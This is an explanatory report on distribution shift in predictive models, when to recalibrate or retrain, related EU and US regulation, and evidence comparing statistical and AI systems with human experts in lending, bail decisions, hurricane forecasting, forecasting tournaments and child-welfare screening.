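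Input checks are worth running because the different kinds of shift often happen together. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends using a change in the inputs as an early sign of concept shift when labels are late. For example, a sudden rise in applications from people who have just changed jobs would be a reason to look into their early payments, but would not by itself justify retraining the model.

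Detectors are hard to evaluate on real data because nobody knows exactly when the changes happened. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore adds artificial changes at known times to seven real data streams, for example by swapping labels or shuffling features. These changes may not closely resemble real ones, such as those caused by a recession.

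### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its probabilities, using relatively few recent cases with known outcomes. About 1,800 loans are enough to estimate a default rate of 5% to within one percentage point, whereas a model that had to estimate 20 separate risks equally well would need about 36,000. Recalibration suits changes that affect everyone's odds alike, such as the recession in the table.

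Recalibration can't repair a wrong ranking. In the earlier example of mass layoffs, the risk of salaried applicants rose to 12% while that of the self-employed stayed at 10%. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, can change the scores but never reverse their order. The best it could do here is give both groups the same risk, 11.6%. Only retraining on enough loans from after the layoffs would let the model rank salaried applicants as the riskier group.

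In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum compared four policies for updating a loan model between 2010 and 2018. One policy, selective updating, compares each year's applicants with those of recent years. If the difference is small, it leaves the model alone. If the difference is moderate, it recalibrates the model only if calibration has become poor. If the difference is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if performance has fallen.

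Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration at 1. They measured instability as the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and in calibration error.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
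| Update selectively | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Selective updating kept more than half of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. Yearly recalibration improved calibration on average but made it less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each recalibration overcorrected for the previous year's peculiarities.

The evidence that selective updating is more stable is weak. The uncertainty intervals for instability overlap almost completely (0.026–0.069 for selective updating and 0.028–0.066 for yearly retraining). The researchers also chose the thresholds for selective updating using the same nine years they tested it on. Their measure also counts improvements as instability. When they counted only the years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining was slightly more stable.

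One retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units rather than 12, and the extra 5 may be for the initial training. The original model was trained on only two and a half years of loans, so part of the benefit of retraining may come from having more cases rather than newer ones.

The largest difference between this experiment and real lending is label delay, the wait before a loan's outcome is known. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that the outcomes of each year's loans were known by the end of that year, a simplification they acknowledge. With a delay of one to three years, all the updating policies would have to use older outcomes. Selective updating might also trigger retraining in response to a change that had already passed.

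Whether a lender should update selectively or every year depends on how much a 0.02 gain in AUC is worth to it. For a large lender, even that small improvement in ranking may cover the cost of retraining every year. A small lender with few new defaults has less to gain, and each retraining makes its model depend more on chance patterns in those few cases.

### Suspending automatic decisions

After a sudden change, a lender may have no suitable cases for recalibration or retraining. In *dashi*, a paper on a software library for analysing changes in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) recommend reviewing the system urgently after such a change and restricting or freezing its automated use until it is safe again. If new data is available, they recommend following the review with recalibration or retraining that gives more weight to cases from after the change. For gradual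 change, they recommend scheduled retraining and recalibration, and for seasonal change, separate corrections or models for each season.

This is advice rather than a tested result, but one of their examples supports treating sudden changes separately. They analysed 2.6 million emergency calls made in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025, using dispatchers' notes to predict whether a patient's life was in danger. At the end of 2014, new protocols and a new way of storing information abruptly changed the notes. Models trained only on the earliest notes did worst on later calls. In 2020, however, every model did unusually well, whichever years it was trained on. The researchers think lockdowns had reduced the variety of emergencies and made the calls easier to classify. A sudden change in conditions can therefore make a system look better for a while.

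Suspending the system helps only if its replacement makes better decisions. If a bank stops lending, it also loses the outcomes it needs to update the model. It could instead send only the affected applicants to human reviewers, such as salaried applicants after the layoffs, and continue to approve some of them. The bank could then use their early payments to judge when it can safely recalibrate or retrain the model.

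### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of this monitoring compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and a statement of its accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it as well, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

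An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Solozobov points out that the Act doesn't specify how to monitor a system whose outcomes are not yet known, so lenders must decide how far they can rely on input checks and early payments.

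US law deals with a different obstacle, the need for regulators to review changes to medical software. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that they describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer could use a plan to retrain a model every year on data from new patients, but a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

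## How automated systems compare with experts

A lender that suspends its model after a sudden change leaves the decisions to its loan officers, who may decide better or worse than the model. Past results seldom show which is better, because officers and models have usually handled different applicants, at different times and with different information.

### What makes a comparison fair

Experts and automated systems should judge the same cases, since some are harder than others. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of wind speed in the Atlantic were off by 29 km/h on average, 45% more than in the previous five years. Cangialosi and colleagues compare this with the error of a simple formula that uses only a storm's recent behaviour and records of past storms. The formula's error rose by 65%, so the storms were harder to forecast. The forecasters' errors were 43%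 smaller than the formula's in the earlier years and 50% smaller in 2025, so the forecasters improved relative to the formula even though their own errors grew.

An expert and a model need the same information if a comparison is to show which uses it better. A loan officer who interviews an applicant may notice something that the model never receives, while the model may use hundreds of past payments that the officer has no time to read. A lender choosing between the two would rather let each use whatever it normally has, but the result then doesn't show whether the winner used its information better or just had better information.

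The timing of the predictions being compared can favour either the automated system or the experts. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, looked accurate only when the test included scores it produced after doctors had begun to act. A fair test against doctors would leave those scores out.

A fair comparison also requires that the outcome not depend on who decided. A hurricane takes the same path whatever the forecast, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid (the problem of selective labels). In some studies, experts' own judgments are used as the correct answers. Gourabathina and colleagues counted the majority view of three physicians as correct in their triage study, so the study couldn't have revealed an error that most physicians make.

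### Formulas and clinicians

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, reviewed the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same thing, such as whether students would succeed in training or prisoners would violate parole. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

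In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. By one count, formulas did substantially better in just under half of the studies and about equally well in almost as many. Clinicians did substantially better in only eight, and in most of those they had more information than the formula used. Experience made little difference to how well clinicians did, and they did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

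When a formula and an expert predict equally well, the formula is usually the better choice, because each prediction costs almost nothing once the formula has been built. But the studies compared ways of combining information, which someone still has to collect. For example, a formula that uses a clinician's rating of symptom severity can't replace the clinician altogether.

### Why simple formulas do well

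A formula gives the same answer every time it receives the same case, whereas an expert's answer may vary with fatigue, mood or the previous case. Suppose an expert follows a sound rule whose predictions have a correlation of r with the outcome, but adds random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. If k is the variance of this random part divided by the variance of the rule's predictions, the expert's correlation with the outcome falls to

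r / √(1 + k)

With r = 0.50 and k = 0.5, it falls to 0.41. A formula that copied the expert's rule would keep the 0.50, using only what the expert already knows.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

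Formulas can also weight each feature according to its actual relation to the outcome, but the exact weights often matter little. Suppose two features, put on a common scale, have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. The predictions of a formula that weights them equally will have a correlation of 0.98 with those of the best formula. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed examples in which equal weights, and even random weights with the right signs, predicted better than experts did.

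Most of the advantage therefore comes from choosing the right features and using them consistently. Equal weights may also help a simple formula when conditions change a little, because they don't depend on the details of one set of training cases.

This research provides little evidence about larger changes. A study that tests clinicians and a formula on patients from the same clinics and years shows which is better under those conditions. If a new treatment later improved patients' prospects, the clinicians might learn of it within weeks. The formula, still based on earlier patients, would make the same mistake in every case, so its consistency would be a weakness.

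Experts in different fields also have different opportunities to learn. Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people develop reliable judgement when their work has stable patterns and they find out quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out within days, while a psychologist who predicts a patient's relapse may wait years or never find out. The clinicians' results in the 136 studies may therefore be a poor guide to how well forecasters can perform.

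### Judges and an algorithm in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge may have to decide whether to release the defendant until trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares these decisions with an algorithm's, using data on about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the researchers could measure the judges and the algorithm against the same goal. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

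The algorithm was a series of decision trees, like Tiwari's loan model. It predicted the risk of a missed court date from the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released did not return to court. This finding needs no assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because it uses only the outcomes of defendants whom judges did release.

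Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated using the algorithm's ranking to decide whom to release. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed court dates.

These larger figures depend on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. In the main simulation, the researchers assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded features. But judges see things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and might have detained people for good reasons. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with higher assumed risks for the detained defendants, and the gains shrank but did not disappear.

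They also avoided this guesswork by comparing lenient and strict judges, as in the earlier example of the two loan officers. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss a court date, and the stricter judge releases 700, of whom 98 do. The algorithm then picks the 100 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 800. If 45 of those 100 missed a court date, detaining all 100 would leave 700 people released and 75 missed dates. That is 23 fewer missed dates than under the stricter judge, with the same number of people released.

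Every outcome in this test is known because the lenient judge released all 800 people. In the real data, the algorithm also did better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional people to detain. But the test can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the most lenient judges would have detained, so the estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail is less certain than the finding that judges released many people at very high risk.

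Another objection is that judges may care about more than missed court dates. If they also wanted to prevent violence, an algorithm could beat them on court attendance by ignoring that goal. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and found that the algorithm could improve on those as well while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. These checks can cover only what the records contain. Arrest records, for example, depend partly on where the police patrol, and no record measures how much more a week in jail harms one defendant than another.

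The researchers also fitted a model to the judges' decisions and found that its decisions would have been better than the judges' own. This repeats Goldberg's result on a much larger scale and suggests that the judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent.

### What happened when courts used risk scores

A simulation assumes that the court follows the algorithm, but in practice judges receive a score and then decide. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and new crimes did not fall.

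Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. The judges may have considered youth a reason for mercy, so their departures from the score may not have been errors in predicting risk.

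Both studies compare periods or groups that may have differed in other ways. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was stricter because it randomized whether the judge saw a risk score in each case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* to estimate what would have happened if the score alone had decided who had to pay cash bail. The score did worse than the judge, the opposite of the New York result. But the Wisconsin tool adds up points for a few facts, such as age and previous convictions, while Kleinberg's model was fitted to hundreds of thousands of local cases. A court can't assume that its own tool will outperform its judges just because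 a better-fitted model did in New York.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

Hurricane forecasting meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. The forecast doesn't alter the storm, and everyone learns the outcome within days. The National Hurricane Center tests its official forecasts and the models on the same storms, using versions of the models that were ready before the forecasters' deadline. However, the forecasters and the models don't have the same information. Forecasters see the models' output before they write their own forecast, so the test compares each model with people who have already seen its predictions and those of several other models.

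A Google DeepMind model forecast storm tracks more accurately than any other single model in 2025. According to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article from the Florida television station Local 10, the model starts from a single picture of the current atmosphere. It was trained on the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather and a worldwide archive of past hurricanes to learn how storms develop. The table gives the average error in a storm's forecast position, converted from the center's figures in nautical miles to kilometres.

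| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 4 | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 5 | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was ahead in forecasts looking 12 to 72 hours out. Cangialosi and colleagues call this lead slight, though it was 15–18% from 24 hours onwards. In the eastern Pacific, the two were almost level up to 36 hours, and the model then led from 48 to 120 hours, by as much as 27% at 96 hours.

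The lead appeared at different forecast ranges in the two oceans, so any one row is weak evidence. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these were made six hours apart for the same few storms, so their errors are far from independent. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

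Forecasters did better on intensity, a storm's maximum wind speed. The next table gives the average errors in kilometres per hour.

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 24 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 27 | 29 |
| 5 | 38 | 41 | 26 | 31 |

In the eastern Pacific, official forecasts had smaller errors than DeepMind's model at all eight lead times that the center tests. In the Atlantic, the model had the smaller error at three lead times (36, 48 and 60 hours) and tied at one. Local 10 says the model was better for Atlantic intensity at most lead times, but the center's figures don't support that.

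Part of the forecasters' advantage may come from newer information. Dan Brown, a senior official at the center, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Such data would help most at short range, and the official intensity error 12 hours ahead was 14% smaller than the model's in both oceans. It is less clear that newer information explains the forecasters' lead at five days.

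The past cases a model learns from can matter more than whether it uses AI. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also had an AI model that predicted hurricane tracks well, but Local 10 reports that its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple formula's. ERA5 is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, so a model trained only on it tends to forecast storms that are too weak. DeepMind's developers added recorded hurricane intensities to their model's training data. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction that cut its model's intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). So far the correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to its ensemble.

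### Storms that strengthen quickly

Rapid intensification is an increase of at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. A coastal town may then have to prepare for a major hurricane when the previous day's forecast was for a weak one. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025.

The center scores a forecaster by dividing the number of correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, missed episodes and false alarms. If 20 episodes occur and a forecaster predicts 12, of which 9 happen, there are 9 correct predictions, 11 misses and 3 false alarms, so the score is 9/23, or 0.39. Correctly forecasting that no episode will occur doesn't count, because it is easy on most days.

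In both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 detected more of these episodes than the guidance models did and scored higher on this measure. The comparison probably doesn't include DeepMind's model, which became available partway through the 2025 season, so it is good evidence that forecasters beat the older models, but not that they beat the newest one.

A separate analysis for 2025 by Mark DeMaria compared models that estimate the probability of rapid intensification. DeepMind's ensemble performed best two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter lead times, Local 10 reports. DeepMind changed the program that tracks storms in its forecasts in September 2025, which may have affected the results.

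The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, show how hard it is to separate the skill of forecasters from that of models. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than every model up to 96 hours ahead. For the storm's track, DeepMind's model was about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. The National Hurricane Center predicted that Melissa would reach category 5, the highest, while it was still in category 1. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, forecasters made that prediction largely because of DeepMind's model. Their success on intensity was therefore partly due to the model, although they improved on its forecasts.

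### The 2026 season

James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. In his figures, which Local 10 published, DeepMind's lead over official track forecasts reached 30% at five days, but the two were about level on intensity. The results don't cover Atlantic hurricanes because there hadn't been any yet that season.

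In October, three days before Hurricane Isaias reached Florida, the main physics-based models had it heading for Louisiana or Mississippi. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) cites an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that the physics-based ensembles had track errors more than double the five-year average and put landfall at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's AI model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted landfall was the closest to the actual one.

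The center's director, Michael Brennan, nevertheless said that official forecasts of Isaias's intensity were 20–40% more accurate than the model's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). He also said the model predicted the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific poorly. A season's average is a better guide than either storm alone.

Lowry reports that in Franklin's preliminary figures from mid-October, DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The final comparison will probably take until spring 2027, since the center published its 2025 results in March 2026. The Atlantic sample will be small. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there, including one hurricane, Isaias. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, including ten hurricanes,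 according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

### What forecasters add to the models

Forecasters used AI models more as they gained experience with them. The National Weather Service describes 2025 as a season of experimentation. KSL reports that by October 2026, forecasters were keeping the official forecast for Isaias close to DeepMind's. The more closely forecasters follow the model, the less we can learn from comparing the two forecasts about how well they would do without it.

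Comparing the forecasters with a formula that combines the same models is a better test of their own contribution. The center's formula, HCCA, weights models by their past accuracy and corrects their usual biases. In 2025, official track forecasts had smaller errors than HCCA at seven of eight lead times in the Atlantic and five of eight in the eastern Pacific. Most of the differences were small, but the experts still did better than Meehl's or Grove's work would suggest.

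The forecasters may have had an advantage in that comparison. They could consult DeepMind's model for most of 2025, but the center added it to some of its combined forecasts only in 2026, as Brown told The Straits Times. By September 2026, HCCA's intensity forecasts were more accurate than both DeepMind's and the official ones, according to Franklin's figures. If that holds through the end of the season, it would fit the older finding that a consistent formula combines information at least as well as people do.

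Forecasters also try to keep their forecasts steady, which the error tables don't measure. People find it hard to decide on an evacuation if the forecast moves back and forth every six hours, so the center changes its forecasts gradually. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day track forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the main physics-based models or HCCA. Cangialosi and colleagues did not include DeepMind's model in this comparison.

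Adjusting a forecast gradually can make it more or less accurate than the model it follows. Suppose a forecaster starts with the first model run, then moves the forecast halfway to each new run. If four runs in a row put landfall 100 km too far east, 60 km too far west, 80 km too far east and 20 km too far west, the model's average error is 65 km. The forecaster's errors are 100, 20, 50 and 15 km, an average of 46 km. But if the model steadily improves, with errors of 200, 120, 60 and 20 km all on the same side, the forecaster's average error is 134 km and the model's is 100 km.

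DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a more easterly track. The official forecast moved steadily east and, in Franklin's view, had the right track sooner, Local 10 reports. For Isaias, by contrast, Brennan told CNN that the AI models had been more consistent from run to run than the physics-based ones, which was part of the reason forecasters relied on them.

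DeepMind's lead in accuracy may therefore exist partly because the center chooses to give up some accuracy for steadier forecasts. Nobody has measured how much of the lead this explains. One could smooth the model's forecasts until they changed as little as the official ones, then compare the errors again. This comparison would still leave out the forecasters' other work, such as translating a track and a wind speed into the hazards that a particular place should prepare for. Brennan emphasises this work in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

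### Questions about world events

Forecasting tournaments extend the comparison to politics, economics and other fields where no physical model exists. A typical question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates by a certain date. The forecaster gives a probability, and the organisers score it once the answer is known. Because the questions are about the future, a language model cannot have read the answers in its training data, as it can in tests on past events.

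ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly tests language models on new forecasting questions. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from data series such as economic statistics. The human comparison group includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the first results, the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model.

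By October 2025, the gap between the best models and superforecasters had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25). The models' best score had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with an uncertainty interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

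That date was a projection, and the scores behind it predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they don't show what current models can do. The comparison also didn't rely entirely on the same cases. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while newer models answered later ones, so the institute had to adjust the scores for the difficulty of each set. An error in that adjustment could account for part of a gap as small as 0.02.

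Models and experts can also have different information. Some versions of the test give the model the current market price for questions from prediction markets. The model can then score well by repeating that price, which already reflects the judgement of many people. Hurricane forecasters benefit in a similar way from seeing DeepMind's output.

Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, have people and automated systems forecast the same questions over the same period. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters still beat a team of the best bots. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of most of the human participants. The two results are compatible because the professionals were a selected group and the organisers combined their forecasts, and averaging cancels some individual errors. Such a system would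 have been more useful to a company that could otherwise consult only one ordinary forecaster than to one with a team of professionals.

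## When an expert should overrule the system

Even when a model is more accurate than an expert on average, the expert may know something decisive about a particular case. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review found that formulas usually matched or beat clinicians, gave the standard example. A formula gives a 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, which has no feature for broken legs because they are so rare.

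An override helps if the expert has relevant information that the model lacks and gives it the right weight, which is often the harder part. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a man will go to the cinema. The odds are nine to one, so a new fact reverses the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among similar people who go out. If a broken leg is 100 times as common among those who stay at home, learning that he has one lowers the probability to about 8%. If the expert notices only that he looks tired, which is twice as common among those who stay at home, the probability falls to 82% and the formula's prediction should stand.

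### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases as yes or no and gets 800 right. Each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides improve accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. An expert who overrode 100 cases at random would correct about 20 errors and create about 80. More than 400 overrides would lower accuracy even if they included all 200 of the model's errors. Frequent overrides therefore usually do harm, because facts as decisive as a broken leg are rare, while experts come across weaker reasons for doubt every day.

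The break-even point changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. The lender with a threshold of 0.23 gains by refusing applicants the model would approve if more than 23% of them would default, and by approving applicants the model would refuse if fewer than 23% would. The lender can check these approvals by seeing how many of the applicants default. Because of selective labels, it can check the refusals only if it lends to some of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse.

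### Testing whether experts know more than the model

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a test for whether experts have information that a model lacks. The test groups cases that the available models cannot tell apart, then asks whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome within a group. Formally, a group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f under consideration,

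|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together, and α is a small number. Within such a group, a model's score adds almost no information about who will have the outcome.

Suppose every one of a lender's models gives each of 100 loan applicants a 20% risk of default, and 20 of them default. A loan officer doubts 30 of the applicants, and 12 of those default, compared with 8 of the other 70. The covariance between the officer's doubts and the defaults is 0.12 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, so the doubts contain information missing from the models' predictions. Predicting 40% for the first group and 11% for the second lowers the average squared error from 0.160 to 0.143. Alur and colleagues prove that a correction of this kind has a lower average squared error than every model under consideration, by at least four times the squared covariance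 (0.0144 here) minus an allowance of 2α for imperfect grouping.

With a threshold of 0.23, the lender would have approved all 100 applicants but should now refuse the 30 the officer doubts. Eighteen of those 30 would have repaid, so the officer is wrong about most of them. Refusing all 30 still leaves the lender better off, because avoiding 12 defaults is worth about as much as 40 repaid loans.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to eight algorithms from a public competition, which checked 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. They took the majority view of five radiologists as the correct answer and compared the algorithms with three other radiologists. Overall, the three radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients, and the three radiologists could identify some of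 those who did not have the condition.

The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had overruled the algorithms on every disagreement.

| | False positives corrected | True cases missed | Correct out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
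| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

The radiologists' judgements contained information that the algorithms had missed, but letting them overrule the algorithms would have added at most one correct answer. It would be better to use their judgement to adjust the probability, as in the loan example, and then weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so Alur and colleagues consider the result a lower limit on what a doctor who had also examined the patient could add. But the correct answers were based on other radiologists' opinions, which may have favoured the radiologists. In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time and a model 72.2%, but the participants' guesses still helped predict success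 among groups that the model scored similarly.

The test assumes that conditions stay the same. An officer whose doubts were informative last year may have been relying on a sign that no longer matters, so a lender would need to repeat the test on recent outcomes.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Experts can also overrule a system because its inputs are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home reached 18, the screen showed the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

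Some scores were wrong because live database queries returned zeros where the records contained other values, but most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases shown as mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly shown as mandatory. They would have investigated some of the mislabelled cases even without the label, because they investigated about 45% of all calls and some of the mislabelled cases may have deserved it.

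Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This suggests that staff had recognised real risk, although the comparison leaves out families who were not investigated.

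The hotline staff met the condition for a useful override because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have always worked with the score, might not do as well. The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

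### Learning from cases on which experts agree

The hotline model had another limitation that correct inputs would not have fixed. It predicted whether a child would be removed from home, but some children at risk need help without being removed. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) tried to use past staff decisions to teach a model about these children.

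The records contained only one decision per call, so the researchers had to infer where experts would agree. They fitted a model to the decisions and looked for cases where it could predict the decision with near certainty. They then estimated how much each staff member's past decisions had influenced that prediction, and excluded cases where it depended on only a few people. For the remaining cases, they replaced the outcome label with the staff decision, then fitted a new model to this mixture of decisions and outcomes.

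On 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, the new model identified families who later received services, or whose reported problems an investigator confirmed, better than a model fitted only to removals did. It predicted removals about as well. The method can also supply labels for some cases whose outcomes nobody observed because experts always made the same decision.

But experts can agree and still be wrong. In simulations based on emergency-department patients, the method raised the AUC from about 0.80 to 0.86 when experts agreed for good reasons. When the researchers made every simulated expert turn away all women, the AUC fell to 0.60. No one can tell from the decisions alone whether experts agree for good reasons or because they share a bias. A similar problem would arise if the experts had all followed a rule that is now outdated.

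### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks that were scored differently. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

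| | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one study they cite, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and people using the AI 90%. Adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's answers made no significant difference across the experiments.

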